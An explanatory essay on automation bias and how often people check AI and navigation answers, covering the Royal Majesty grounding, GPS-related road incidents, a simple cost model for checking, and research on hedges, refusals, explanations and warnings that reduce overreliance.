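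The cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston at noon on June 9, 1995. Less than an hour later, the cable to its GPS antenna came loose. Without satellite signals, the GPS receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its speed and heading without accounting for wind or current. The wind and sea slowly pushed the ship west of its route. It ran aground near Nantucket Island at 10:25 the next evening, about 33½ hours after the first loss of signal and 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. None of the 1,509 people on board was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

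The official US accident report, the NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), describes several checks that failed. When the receiver lost the satellite signal, it sounded an alarm for one second and displayed the letters "DR" and "SOL". The letters were very small, and the receiver was in a chart room behind the main console. The officers went to it every hour to copy the ship's position onto a chart, but none of them noticed the letters.

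The hourly plotting used positions from the GPS, so it could not serve as an independent check on the GPS. The ship also had an alarm that compared the GPS position with the autopilot's estimate. Once the GPS switched to dead reckoning, it used the same speed and heading data as the autopilot, so the two positions agreed almost perfectly and the alarm never sounded.

The officers could have checked the ship's position against a separate Loran-C receiver, which used radio signals from transmitters on land. The receiver showed the correct position when the captain looked at it after the grounding. The NTSB concluded that the officers had not been deliberately comparing the two systems.

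The chief officer testified that he had compared them at 5 and 6 p.m. on the second day and found a difference of about one mile. If the ship drifted at a steady rate, the difference would have been about 14 miles by 5 p.m. Perhaps he misremembered or misread one of the displays. His testimony is another reason to be careful with people's own accounts of how often they check.

The officers also had evidence from the radar and the lookouts. That evening the chief officer saw an object on the radar where he expected the buoy marking the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes, but glare from the setting sun kept him from confirming it by eye. The object was probably a different buoy, marking a wreck about 17 miles to the west. On the next watch, lookouts reported a yellow light, several high red lights and finally blue and white water straight ahead. The second officer acknowledged these reports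 but did nothing. He also didn't find the next buoy, but told the master that he had seen it, because he had "checked the GPS and was on track".

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) distinguishes two forms of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of doing one's own search. In the weak form, people don't consult contrary evidence that is easily available. In the strong form, they know about the evidence and follow the machine anyway. Nobody compared the Loran-C position with the GPS carefully enough to see the error, which fits the weak form. The second officer was closer to the strong form, because the lookouts had told him about the lights and he still relied on the display.

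The officers who copied the GPS position don't fit either form neatly. They looked at the right screen, but to read the coordinates, not to check for a warning. So people can miss evidence that is visible, even when they are required to look at it every hour. The NTSB also blamed poor training and equipment design, and suggested that the officers may have stopped using a second source because the GPS had worked well for three and a half years.

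### Drivers who followed the route

Drivers get much less training than ship's officers, but they can see the road. *Understanding “Death by GPS”* (Lin, Kuehl and colleagues, 2017) examined incidents that seeing the road didn't prevent. No police force or safety agency the researchers contacted recorded such incidents, so they searched a news database for English-language stories published since 2010. After removing opinion columns and duplicate reports, they had 158 stories, each about a different incident involving a navigation device or map app.

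| Type of incident | Number |
|---|---|
| Crash | 90 |
| Stranded or stuck | 31 |
| Long detour or wrong destination | 25 |
| Driving on the wrong side of the road | 7 |
| Trespassing | 5 |

In total, 52 people died. Other incidents were much less serious. One group of skiers heading for La Plagne, a resort in the Alps, ended up in a town called Plagne, 715 kilometers away.

Not all of these people were misled users. Distraction played a part in 21 of the deadly incidents, nearly half. One driver killed a cyclist while zooming in on the map, which could have happened even with correct directions.

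The stories gave enough information to identify a technological cause in about 120 cases. The most common cause, in 64 of those cases, was missing or wrong information about a real road. For example, the map might not show that a road was unpaved or that a bridge was too low for a truck. Such errors are hard to notice early because the road exists and its first kilometer may look fine. A dirt road that is safe in dry weather can trap a car after heavy rain.

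Sometimes the direction was merely ambiguous. One driver came at night to a freeway ramp next to a railroad track. He followed his device's instruction to turn right and drove onto the track. Ten kilometers later a train destroyed his car, but he jumped out first.

Drivers were away from their home region in 78% of the incidents where the researchers could tell. One woman who drove into a swamp explained, "This was the road it told me to take", and added that she didn't know the area. A local driver could have compared the direction with what they knew of the area. But the 78% doesn't show how much riskier unfamiliar roads are, because people probably use navigation more when away from home.

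Nobody can calculate a rate from Lin and colleagues' collection, because they don't know what share of incidents reached the news. If it was one in ten, there were about 1,600 incidents, and if it was one in a thousand, there were 158,000. Newspapers prefer dramatic stories, which probably makes deaths look more common than they are, but if a driver died alone, there may have been no evidence that a navigation device was involved. The collection also leaves out trips that went well and drivers who noticed a wrong direction and turned round. Without those drivers, nobody can work out a detection rate.

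The collection also does not give the net number of people misled, since people got lost with paper maps too. Lin and colleagues say that navigation devices have probably saved many lives, for instance by guiding people to emergency help.

### One error on the map

Philip Paxson drowned on September 30, 2022, when his car went off a collapsed bridge in Hickory, North Carolina. His family sued Google for negligence the following September, alleging that he was following directions from Google Maps (Schoenbaum, Associated Press, 2023).

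Schoenbaum reports that another Hickory resident had already used the map's "suggest an edit" feature in September 2020 to warn Google that it was directing drivers over the bridge. The court filing includes a November 2020 email in which Google confirmed it had received her report and was reviewing the change. The lawsuit claims that Google took no further action. These are the family's allegations as of the day after they sued, not a court's findings. Google expressed sympathy for the family and said it was reviewing the lawsuit.

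If the allegations are right, the resident's check protected only her and anyone she told. Every other driver whose route crossed the bridge would have received the same wrong direction until Google changed the map. Suppose that was ten drivers a day. In the two years between her report and Paxson's death, about 7,300 drivers would have been exposed to the error. Even if 99.9% of them noticed the missing bridge in time, about seven would have driven off the edge. (The ten a day and the 99.9% are both assumptions. The true number of exposed drivers could be much lower, particularly if most people who used the road were locals who knew about the bridge.)

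A paper map with the same mistake would also have misled people, but Google, unlike its publisher, could correct every copy at once, so a delay in dealing with one report matters a great deal.

### What carries over to travel advice from chatbots

The percentages from the flight simulator don't apply to chatbots. The students were steering with a joystick and watching gauges that kept changing. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation (2010)*, a review of earlier studies, found that both experts and beginners monitor automation poorly when other tasks compete for their attention. Someone planning a holiday doesn't have to steer or watch gauges, and can take all evening to check the advice.

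But someone planning a trip at home has less to check the advice against. A driver may notice that a road is getting narrower, while a person reading about a mountain trail can't see that it is covered in ice. If the chatbot doesn't mention ice, the reader may assume there isn't any, much as the students assumed that nothing had happened when the aid made no announcement.

Chatbots can also write convincing descriptions of places that don't exist, such as a canyon or a hot spring. This kind of mistake is rare in navigation, where missing or wrong geographic objects, such as roads, were a cause in only five of the incidents that Lin and colleagues collected. An invented place should be easy to catch by looking for it on an official map. It is harder to catch a chatbot describing a difficult climb as an easy walk, since the trail is real and will be on the map.

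The lesson about independent checks applies well to travel advice from chatbots. A traveler who asks the same chatbot whether its route is safe is doing much the same as the officers who copied the GPS position onto a chart, because both are still relying on the original source. A park's website or a call to the ranger station is more like the Loran-C receiver, a separate source that helps only if the traveler compares it with the chatbot's answer.

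None of these studies measured how often travelers check a chatbot's answers. The closest evidence is the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, in which most people checked either every answer or none, but they had little at stake. People might check more carefully before a dangerous hike, or less carefully before an ordinary day out.

Some wrong travel answers, such as the American insurance rule that two chatbots gave a British journalist, may go unnoticed until an insurer refuses to pay. People discover other errors sooner, but often still too late. Suppose a chatbot tells 1,000 hikers that the last bus back from a trail leaves at 7 p.m., when it leaves at 5. If 40% look up the timetable at home, and half of the others read the sign at the bus stop when they arrive, the remaining 300 will come down at 6:30 and find that they have missed the last bus. They will probably check the timetable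 on their next trip. Hikers who have had fifty correct bus times from the same chatbot have less reason to check. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people who had seen an AI adviser get every earlier question right were the most likely to follow it when it was wrong.

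## Why do people check so little, and does better AI make them check less?

A hiker who has had fifty correct bus times from a chatbot may be right not to look up the next one. A check takes time, and it helps only if the answer is wrong and the check reveals the error. For someone who wants to keep their own costs down, checking pays when

error rate × detection rate × loss avoided > cost of the check

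Suppose a wrong answer costs the user $50, a check takes $1 worth of time, and checks reveal 80% of wrong answers. If the system is wrong 9% of the time, a check saves $3.60 on average, well over the $1 it takes. At an error rate of 2%, it saves only 80 cents and isn't worth making. The break-even error rate is 2.5%.

The table shows what happens if everyone follows this rule and believes every wrong answer that a check doesn't reveal.

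| Error rate | Average saving from a check | Do people check? | People misled per 100 answers | Cost of checks and errors per 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | $3.60 | Yes | 1.8 | $190 |
| 3% | $1.20 | Yes | 0.6 | $130 |
| 2% | $0.80 | No | 2.0 | $100 |
| 1% | $0.40 | No | 1.0 | $50 |

The system with a 2% error rate misleads slightly more people than the one with 9%, and more than three times as many as the one with 3%, because nobody checks its answers. Yet users' total loss falls with each drop in the error rate, so they are better off on average with the more accurate system.

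*AI-Augmented Research* (2026) derives a similar rule for people who read research papers, and adds the option of ignoring a paper altogether. Suppose a correct finding is worth $10 to the reader, a wrong one does $50 of damage, and a $1 check always reveals which it is. The reader should then ignore the finding if its chance of being right is below 10%, check it if the chance is between 10% and 98%, and trust it if the chance is higher. If a check costs more than about $8.33, checking is never the best choice.

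### How much depends on the assumptions

Everyone in the example stops checking at the same error rate because everyone has the same costs. Suppose instead that the cost of a check varies evenly across users, from nothing to $2. At an error rate of 2%, two in five users still check, and the system misleads 1.36 people per 100 answers, fewer than the 1.8 at 9%. But the number misled still rises from 1.0 to about 1.6 as the error rate falls from 5% to 3%. So a more accurate system can mislead more people, but only if the improvement falls in the range where many users stop checking.

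The cost of a check varies a lot in practice. *Alignment Debt* (2025) points out that slow connections, expensive mobile data, paywalls and a lack of local sources make it harder to verify an answer. For someone whose check costs $4, the break-even error rate is 10%. That person won't check a system that is wrong 9% of the time, and so will believe nine wrong answers in 100 instead of the 1.8 they would believe if they checked.

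Finding an error also creates more work, and *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) includes the cost of redoing the task. If finding the right answer costs another $10, the break-even error rate in the example rises from 2.5% to about 3.1%. In the paper, people also choose how thoroughly to check. A quick look catches the obvious errors, but catching the rest might require an expert or a fresh calculation, so the 80% detection rate depends partly on how thoroughly people choose to check.

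Users also don't know the error rate. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) asked Americans what else they wanted to know about AI, and some asked how often it is wrong and on which subjects. If a user believes the error rate is 2% when it is 9% for the questions she asks, skipping the check costs her $2.60 per answer on average.

### Do people check less when a machine is more reliable?

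Researchers call it *complacency* when people monitor a machine too little because it usually works. According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, it occurs when other tasks compete for people's attention, as they did in the flight simulator experiment by Skitka and her colleagues. But that experiment compared having an aid with having none, so it doesn't show whether people would check a better aid less than a worse one.

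In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua did vary the quality of an AI, although it wasn't a language model. He hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés each and pick candidates with strong math skills. The résumés were based on data from an international survey that included people's math performance, so he knew which choices were right. Some recruiters had no AI, and others received AI recommendations of differing quality and knew roughly how good the recommendations were.

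Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, worked out these figures from Dell'Acqua's results:

| | AI alone | Recruiters |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 72.3% correct |
| Lower-quality AI | 75% correct | 75.4% correct |
| Higher-quality AI | 85% correct | 74.4% correct |

Recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each résumé and were more likely to automatically select the candidate it recommended. Dell'Acqua concludes that they had stopped paying attention. Collins replies that they would have done much better if they had paid no attention and copied every recommendation, which would have given them 85% accuracy. They overruled the AI too readily and were usually wrong when they did.

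Collins also doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate. It was only one point on the actual decisions, and barely statistically significant on a measure that accounted for the recruiters' confidence. He is more optimistic about the findings on time and effort. So the experiment is fairly good evidence that people put in less effort when they think an AI is better, but weak evidence that this makes the final decisions worse.

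Dell'Acqua's mathematical model shows how decisions could get worse. A recruiter does all the work when the AI is useless and doesn't need to when it is perfect. With an AI between these extremes, recruiters follow its recommendations whenever they seem certain enough, and some of those are wrong. However, Dell'Acqua assumes that a recruiter who makes an effort always decides correctly, whereas the real recruiters without AI were right only 72% of the time. He acknowledges that this is a simplification and argues that the tension between AI quality and human effort would remain without it.

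Nobody seems to have run the equivalent experiment with a chatbot, for example by comparing error rates of 9% and 2%. Jones and colleagues only compared advisers that had always been right with ones that had always been wrong. An experiment with more realistic error rates would need many more participants to produce enough wrong answers.

### Rare errors are harder to spot

The worked example also assumes that a check works equally well at every error rate, but research on visual search suggests that people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looking for objects such as tools in cluttered images became surprisingly inaccurate when the objects were rare. In an artificial baggage-screening task described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the share of targets that people missed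 rose fourfold when the share of images containing one fell from 50% to 1%.

Later studies found the same pattern. elEconomista quotes Wolfe on an experiment in which 13 volunteers looked for guns and knives in bags. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes a test in which experts examined the same cancers twice, once among the usual many healthy cases and once in a set where cancer was common. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports results from players of an airport security game.

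| Search | Missed when targets were more common | Missed when targets were rarer |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons in bags | 7% (in 50% of bags) | 30% (in 2% of bags) |
| Cancers in mammograms | 12% | 30% |
| Illegal items in the game | 8% (over 1% of the time) | 73% (under 0.15% of the time) |

People still miss rare targets after training, as Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) found with new airport screeners in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, argued that many misses are hasty responses that people can correct if given the chance. But letting people correct their responses didn't eliminate the problem in later experiments with realistic X-rays of luggage. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute the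 misses to drifting attention, based on an experiment with 60 people.

This effect alone doesn't cancel the benefit of fewer errors. In the experiment with weapons, people missed 3.5 weapons per 100 bags when weapons were common and only 0.6 when they were rare. But a lower detection rate also makes checking less worthwhile. Suppose at an error rate of 3%, checks reveal only 60% of errors instead of 80%. A check then saves only 90 cents, so people stop checking, and the system misleads 3.0 people per 100 answers instead of 0.6. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) makes the related argument that verifying very accurate AI output can take more work than verifying less accurate output, because the few remaining errors are harder to find.

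These results probably apply better to someone looking for one false figure in a 20-page AI report, which is much like searching luggage, than to a hiker comparing a bus time with the timetable. The hiker already knows exactly where to look.

### Saving effort, misplaced trust, or not being able to tell

Kelley and colleagues, who work for Google and the research arm of the nonprofit Ad Council, ran their survey in May 2025. Of 890 people who gave a usable answer about checking AI output, 75% said they checked at least sometimes and 24% said rarely or never. But only 25% mentioned comparing the output with another source. Others may have done so without mentioning it, but some were only checking tone or grammar.

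Some of those who didn't check seemed to be following something like the break-even rule. They used AI only for unimportant things, or thought that checking defeated the purpose of a tool meant to save time. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, and found that 11% deliberately adjusted their trust to the situation. One trusted ChatGPT 100% when a mistake wouldn't matter, and 70–80% when the answer had to be correct. That is a sensible way to decide when to check, though it makes little sense as an estimate of how often ChatGPT is right. If people don't check because they want to save effort, the remedy is to make checking quicker or easier.

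Other people trust the answer too much. One of Kelley and colleagues' respondents said they never checked because AI tools draw on data that is already on the web. In *Calibrated Trust*, 49% said experiences with false answers hadn't changed their trust, though some of them may have been wary from the start. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied teams answering questions with AI help. An explanation that showed an understanding of the question was a good sign that the AI was right, but people's trust depended more on surface features such as quotations.

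Some people check only when an answer looks suspicious, as 11% told Kelley and colleagues, but a fluent wrong answer may not look suspicious. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), participants who saw no information about the model's uncertainty didn't check its wrong answers significantly more often than its right ones. Making checks easier won't help people who see no reason to check. They need to know where the system tends to fail. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) suggests that a general warning that the system can make mistakes does little.

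But people aren't always too trusting. The teams in *AI, Take the Wheel* gave up a correct answer for the AI's wrong one only 1.7% of the time and missed 3.9% of their chances to benefit from its help.

Finally, some people look carefully and still can't judge the answer. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports an experiment on 122 questions that an AI had been unsure about. Participants adopted 77% of its correct suggestions and 61% of its incorrect ones. When they rejected an incorrect suggestion, they found the right answer only 28.9% of the time. In the small pilot study *On the Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Human Problem-Solving* (2025), 86.4% of participants felt able to verify a solution to a simple problem, but only 59.1% felt able to verify a solution to a complex one.

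Telling these people to check more won't help much. They need a professional or evidence they can understand. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), showing people the evidence an AI had found, without its verdict, raised their accuracy from 71% to 79% on claims the AI had judged correctly. Their accuracy on the other claims did not detectably fall.

It is hard to tell how much each explanation contributes, because most studies record whether people relied on the answer but, as Blanchard and colleagues point out, rarely whether they doubted it or tried to check it. Experiments on wrong answers offer some clues. Money made people only a little more careful in Marcoccia and colleagues' work, so saving effort can't be the whole explanation. Feedback made a large difference for Jones and colleagues' participants, which suggests that misplaced trust matters. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment,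 participants who opened more web pages were no more accurate, perhaps because they couldn't tell which page was right.

### Is it a mistake not to check?

If 40 million people a day each ask a health question, the error rate is 2%, and each wrong answer costs $50, unchecked errors cost $40 million a day. If everyone checked, at $1 per check, and caught 80% of the errors, checking would cost $40 million a day and prevent only $32 million in losses. A larger audience raises both amounts in proportion, so a large total doesn't show that any individual user is wrong not to check. The total is a much better reason for the developer to check, since one correction reaches every user.

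The case for not checking is weaker when losses are uneven. Suppose that of a user's 100 questions, 99 would cost $10 to get wrong and one would cost $4,010. The average is still $50, so at an error rate of 2% a user who considers only the average will never check. That leads to $100 in expected losses. Checking only the answer to the serious question costs $1 and reduces the expected losses by about $64. (The number of wrong answers believed hardly changes, falling from 2.0 to 1.98, so it is a poor measure of the harm.)

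To do this, the user has to recognize that a question is serious, and the patient with the severe headache may not have. Losing $4,010 is also far worse for someone with no savings. That person might reasonably check even when checking costs more than it saves on average, much as people buy insurance.

The rule also leaves out losses to other people. A parent who accepts a wrong dose may give it to a child, and a programmer's mistake may affect thousands of customers. At an error rate of 2%, if each wrong answer costs other people more than $12.50 on top of the user's $50, checking is worthwhile for the group as a whole but still not for the user. A user who doesn't check may then be acting reasonably in her own interest and still be doing something wrong.

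Courts and tribunals sometimes shift part of the loss back to whoever should have checked. Blanchard and colleagues note that several courts have punished lawyers for filing documents with AI-invented citations. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though its website had the correct information elsewhere. Rulings like this give airlines a reason to check their chatbots, but passengers who expect compensation have slightly less reason to check the answers.

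An employer can also pay someone to check, but the pay needed to keep reviewers careful rises sharply as AI errors become rarer, according to research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon described in Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*. In the worked example, a company can't see whether a reviewer checks, so it pays her a bonus whenever the final answer is right. If the AI is wrong 9% of the time, checking raises her chance of the bonus by 7.2 percentage points, so the bonus must be about $14 to make $1 of effort worthwhile. At 2%, it must be $62.50, and she would collect it more than 99% of the time, so the company would pay more for each review than the $50 it loses from a wrong answer.

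## What reduces the number of people misled?

Paying reviewers to be careful can cost more than the errors they catch, so cheaper remedies are worth looking for. A company can mislead fewer people by giving fewer wrong answers, declining to answer when the answer is doubtful, showing the system's confidence more clearly, making answers easier to check, or correcting mistakes sooner.

### Fewer wrong answers

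Halving the error rate halves the number of people misled, if people treat the answers as they did before. In the health illustration, the number would fall from 134,000 a day to 67,000. People may check a better system less, but in this example that would cancel the whole gain only if the share of wrong answers that users take to a doctor fell from 58% to 16%.

One way to reduce errors is to give the model relevant documents before it answers. Blanchard and colleagues note that this can work if the company designs it properly, and that people can also review some answers before users see them. But using documents creates new ways to make mistakes. *VArify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2026), a paper about a research tool for food scientists, describes three: the model can misread the material, the software can fetch the wrong material, and the material itself can be wrong or incomplete. In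 one of the paper's examples, a user asks why spinach is good for gout, and the software looks up gout but not spinach.

### Declining to answer

Kalai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro decline hard questions on which its two answers disagreed. It then gave 19 fewer wrong answers and 10 fewer right ones per 100 questions. If each question comes from a different person, 29 more people get no answer. If those 29 all go to another source and believe it as readily as they would have believed the chatbot, declining misleads fewer people as long as that source is wrong less than about two-thirds of the time.

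The experiment in *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) gives a better idea of how people manage without an AI answer. It gave 404 Americans eight yes-or-no medical questions that most people couldn't answer from memory, and let them use any source they liked. Most participants also saw answers from an AI search engine, which was wrong on four of the questions, but 114 people saw no AI answers. The table compares those 114 with the people who saw ordinary AI answers.

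| | Right answers where the AI was right | Right answers where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People who saw the AI's answer | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| People without AI | 77.9% | 64.7% |

People without AI used their own internet searches for about 93% of their answers, compared with 19% for people with AI. People with AI also spent less time on each question.

If people did as well after a refusal as the group without AI, refusing a question the AI would get wrong would raise the share of right final answers by about 32 percentage points, and refusing one it would get right would lower it by about 11 points. So refusing would raise accuracy on average when the AI's chance of being wrong is above about 25%.

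That threshold treats all mistakes as equally bad. It also assumes that people will search, as participants did when researchers paid them to complete the task. At home, someone might give up or guess, and refusing would then do less good.

### Clearer confidence

A system can also give an answer but mark it as uncertain. Kim and colleagues tested this with two more groups, who saw the same AI answers with a hedge added to half of them. The researchers chose which answers to hedge at random, so the hedging was unrelated to whether the answer was right. One group saw hedges in the first person, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems…", and the other saw impersonal ones, such as "It's not clear, but it seems…".

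| Group | Right final answers |
|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 63.9% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 67.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 72.8% |
| No AI | 74.2% |

The gain from impersonal hedges could be due to chance, but the gain from first-person hedges was statistically significant. First-person hedges also seem to have led to more checking. People who saw them reported doing their own internet search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones.

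The cost was small in this experiment. When the AI was right, people in the first-person group gave the right answer 89.2% of the time if there was a hedge and 92.2% if there wasn't. When the AI was wrong, the hedge raised their accuracy from 43.6% to 52.0%. Impersonal hedges had a higher cost, lowering accuracy from 94.8% to 83.1% when the AI was right. (These figures come from an exploratory analysis, so they are less certain than the totals in the table.)

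In ordinary use, hedging at random would do more harm than good. If the AI were wrong 1% of the time, adding a first-person hedge to 10,000 random answers would save about eight people from a wrong final answer but lead about 300 others to one. By the same figures, a hedge increases the number of right final answers only if the AI's chance of being wrong is above about 26%. The threshold for refusing is almost the same, but hedging does much less good and much less harm than refusing. Even if every wrong answer in the health illustration carried a first-person hedge, the number of people misled would fall only from 134,000 to about 114,000 a day.

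The exact words used to express confidence make a large difference to whether people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 96% of the time when it began "I am certain it's". They relied on "I'm pretty sure it's" 52% of the time and on "I'm pretty confident it's" 84% of the time, although the two phrases mean much the same. Part of the gap between those two may be chance, because the percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 responses per phrase. The effect is far larger than in the medical experiment, probably because people only had to choose between using the answer and looking it up, which is easier than finding the right answer.

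Hedges are most useful when they match the confidence implied by the model's own probabilities. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with 301 people and three models, all now old. Participants read a model's answer with an explanation and estimated the chance that it was right. With the models' ordinary explanations, people generally overestimated the models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions. They were also bad at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of about 0.6 (0.5 is chance), compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' internal confidence. Longer explanations made people more confident without improving their judgment.

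Other participants saw explanations that began with phrases such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". The researchers kept only the ratings where the phrase happened to match the model's internal confidence, to simulate a system that always matched them. In those ratings, people's estimates were closer to the truth, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

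However, participants' own answers didn't become more accurate. In the multiple-choice experiments, they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer was right 39% of the time. They could use only their own knowledge and the model's response, so knowing that an answer was doubtful didn't tell them what the right one was. Matching the wording to the model's confidence should help people more when they can consult a doctor or a reliable website.

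Showing more detail about a model's uncertainty can make people agree with it more or check its answers less. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* compared three ways of showing uncertainty with a plain answer, using 192 people and eight medical questions. One display gave a single score for the whole answer, another scored each step of the reasoning, and the third highlighted uncertain words in red. Highlighting words raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. When each step was scored, people opened a link for 32% of answers, down from 56%, and searched the web for 25%, down from 34%. None of the displays made people's final answers measurably more accurate.

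One reason may be that the model was often confident about its wrong answers. People may also have assumed that unhighlighted words were safe, or felt that the scores for each step made it unnecessary to check the answer themselves.

In its design guidance, Microsoft recommends first-person hedges such as "I am 60% confident that…". It also warns that attempts to reduce overreliance can backfire, and tells designers to test them with the system's users. The experiments above support that warning.

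### Easier checking

A system can supply the evidence for its answer so that people don't have to find it. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of doing this. They showed 162 people answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place or what it found. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong; one, for example, placed a Scottish study in Alberta, Canada. Participants marked each answer as correct or incorrect with one of three kinds of help: the full article, the three most relevant paragraphs, or an explanation written by an AI.

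| Help | Time per answer | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 seconds | 74% | 9% |
| Three paragraphs | 33 seconds | 81% | 16% |
| AI explanation | 25 seconds | 40% | 2% |

(The last two columns are estimates from the published accuracy and acceptance rates. The times cover only answers that people judged correctly.)

People read the explanations quickly but missed more than half of the errors. Overall accuracy was only slightly lower with explanations (81%) than with the full article (86%), and the difference could be due to chance. The explanations made people miss more errors but also stopped them from rejecting right answers.

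If the AI made fewer errors, overall accuracy would be an even worse guide to how many people are misled. Suppose people check 10,000 answers, 1% of them are wrong, and the rates in the table still hold. With the full article, people would accept 26 wrong answers and reject about 900 right ones. With AI explanations, they would accept 60 wrong answers and reject about 190 right ones. People given explanations would make far fewer mistakes in total, but more than twice as many would be misled.

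The study's design made the explanations look worse than a neutral second opinion might have. Participants expected a different AI to check each answer and explain whether it was right, but the researchers had told that AI to justify the answer. It sometimes said the answer was wrong anyway. The result is still relevant to ordinary use because a chatbot that explains its own answer is also likely to justify it.

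For simple facts such as a location, all three kinds of help led to similar accuracy, but for lists and summaries, people with the full article did better than those with an AI explanation. The three paragraphs may leave out something needed to confirm a long answer, which could be why people who saw them rejected correct answers more often.

Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI when they make checking an answer easier than doing the task. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarizes five studies with 731 people in which explanations helped only under that condition. For example, when an explanation shows a route through a maze, people can easily check it by following the line. An explanation that a headache is harmless because it is "consistent with tension" gives the patient nothing she can check.

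Citing sources seems to help more. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes an experiment in which people relied less on the AI's wrong answers, and were more confident in their own answers, when the AI listed its sources. But sources that don't fully support the answer, like many of those in Google's summaries, are less useful for checking it.

Lee and colleagues tried showing people the evidence first, so that they would examine it before the AI's answer could influence them. Six people with food science experience used the system, and some traced mistakes to the evidence or to how the software had looked it up. The study had no comparison group, so it doesn't show how many more errors people caught. It did show that people can't tell an answer has left out a fact if the evidence also lacks it and they don't already know it.

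### Warnings and prompts to think first

A warning is the easiest remedy to add, but the evidence on warnings is mixed. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested three changes to AI advice on estimation problems and on questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam. On the LSAT questions, a disclaimer that stayed on the screen most improved how appropriately people relied on the AI, and it didn't significantly slow them down. Highlighting uncertain words and no longer stating the answer directly both reduced overreliance. But both changes slowed people down, and neither improved appropriate reliance overall, presumably because people also rejected more good advice.

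Blanchard and colleagues cite an experiment in which the standard warning that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" didn't change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. In another study they cite, warnings made people more skeptical of AI in general but didn't reduce the influence of a particular false claim. Describing where an AI tends to fail worked better, and helped people catch errors in three kinds of task. Unlike a general warning, a warning that a chatbot is bad at drug interactions shows users which answers to check.

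Another approach makes people commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. Researchers call this and similar interruptions *cognitive forcing*. *AI Watchdog* reports that cognitive forcing reduces automation bias more reliably than explanations do when people make a single decision. But three versions of it failed in an experiment where 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. They worked particularly poorly for participants who didn't enjoy thinking hard.

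Answering before seeing the AI's answer probably helps most when people already know something about the question. Someone who asks about an unfamiliar medicine can only guess, and has little reason to stick to a guess if the AI disagrees. The AI adviser in Jones and colleagues' study easily persuaded participants who were similarly unsure.

The design of the prompt also matters. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested several prompts for people writing with AI. People missed significantly fewer of the AI's errors with a prompt about assumptions than with a "what if" prompt. But neither differed significantly from having no prompt, so the experiment doesn't show that either was worth adding. How often people doubted correct output did not differ significantly.

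Few of these remedies have reduced overreliance without making people reject more right answers. The disclaimer seems to have done so on the LSAT questions. First-person hedges came close. People who saw them did better when the AI was wrong and, on average, no worse when it was right. Paying people for right answers and giving them feedback also worked in Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments, but chatbot users are rarely paid for right answers and often don't find out which ones were wrong.

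### Faster correction

Correcting a wrong answer sooner reduces the number of people it misleads. Suppose 10,000 people a day ask the same question and get the same wrong answer, which misleads a third of them. The answer will have misled 10,000 people if the company corrects it after three days, and 100,000 if the correction takes 30 days.

The company first has to learn about the error. Suppose one in 10,000 people who get the wrong answer reports it. If 10,000 people a day ask the question, the first report will come after about a day. If only ten people a day ask it, the first report will take about 1,000 days. In both cases, about 10,000 people get the wrong answer before anyone reports it. If the company then takes 30 days to act on the report, another 300,000 people will get the wrong answer to the popular question, compared with only 300 for the rare one. A company with limited staff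 should therefore deal first with reports about popular questions, unless the rare error is much more dangerous. The bridge in Hickory may have been such an exception, since few drivers probably used the road but the mistake could kill them.

A company that keeps users' conversations could in principle search them for the wrong answer and notify everyone who received it. In the example with the 30-day delay, the company would have to send 300,000 notices to reach the 100,000 people who were misled. If half of those misled read the notice, 50,000 would learn of the mistake, though some would already have taken the wrong dose or bought the wrong insurance.

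Such notices needn't overwhelm people. At a 1% error rate, the user in the earlier example who asks 520 questions a year would get about five notices a year, even if the company found every mistake. But a company can't notify someone who read a search summary without signing in.

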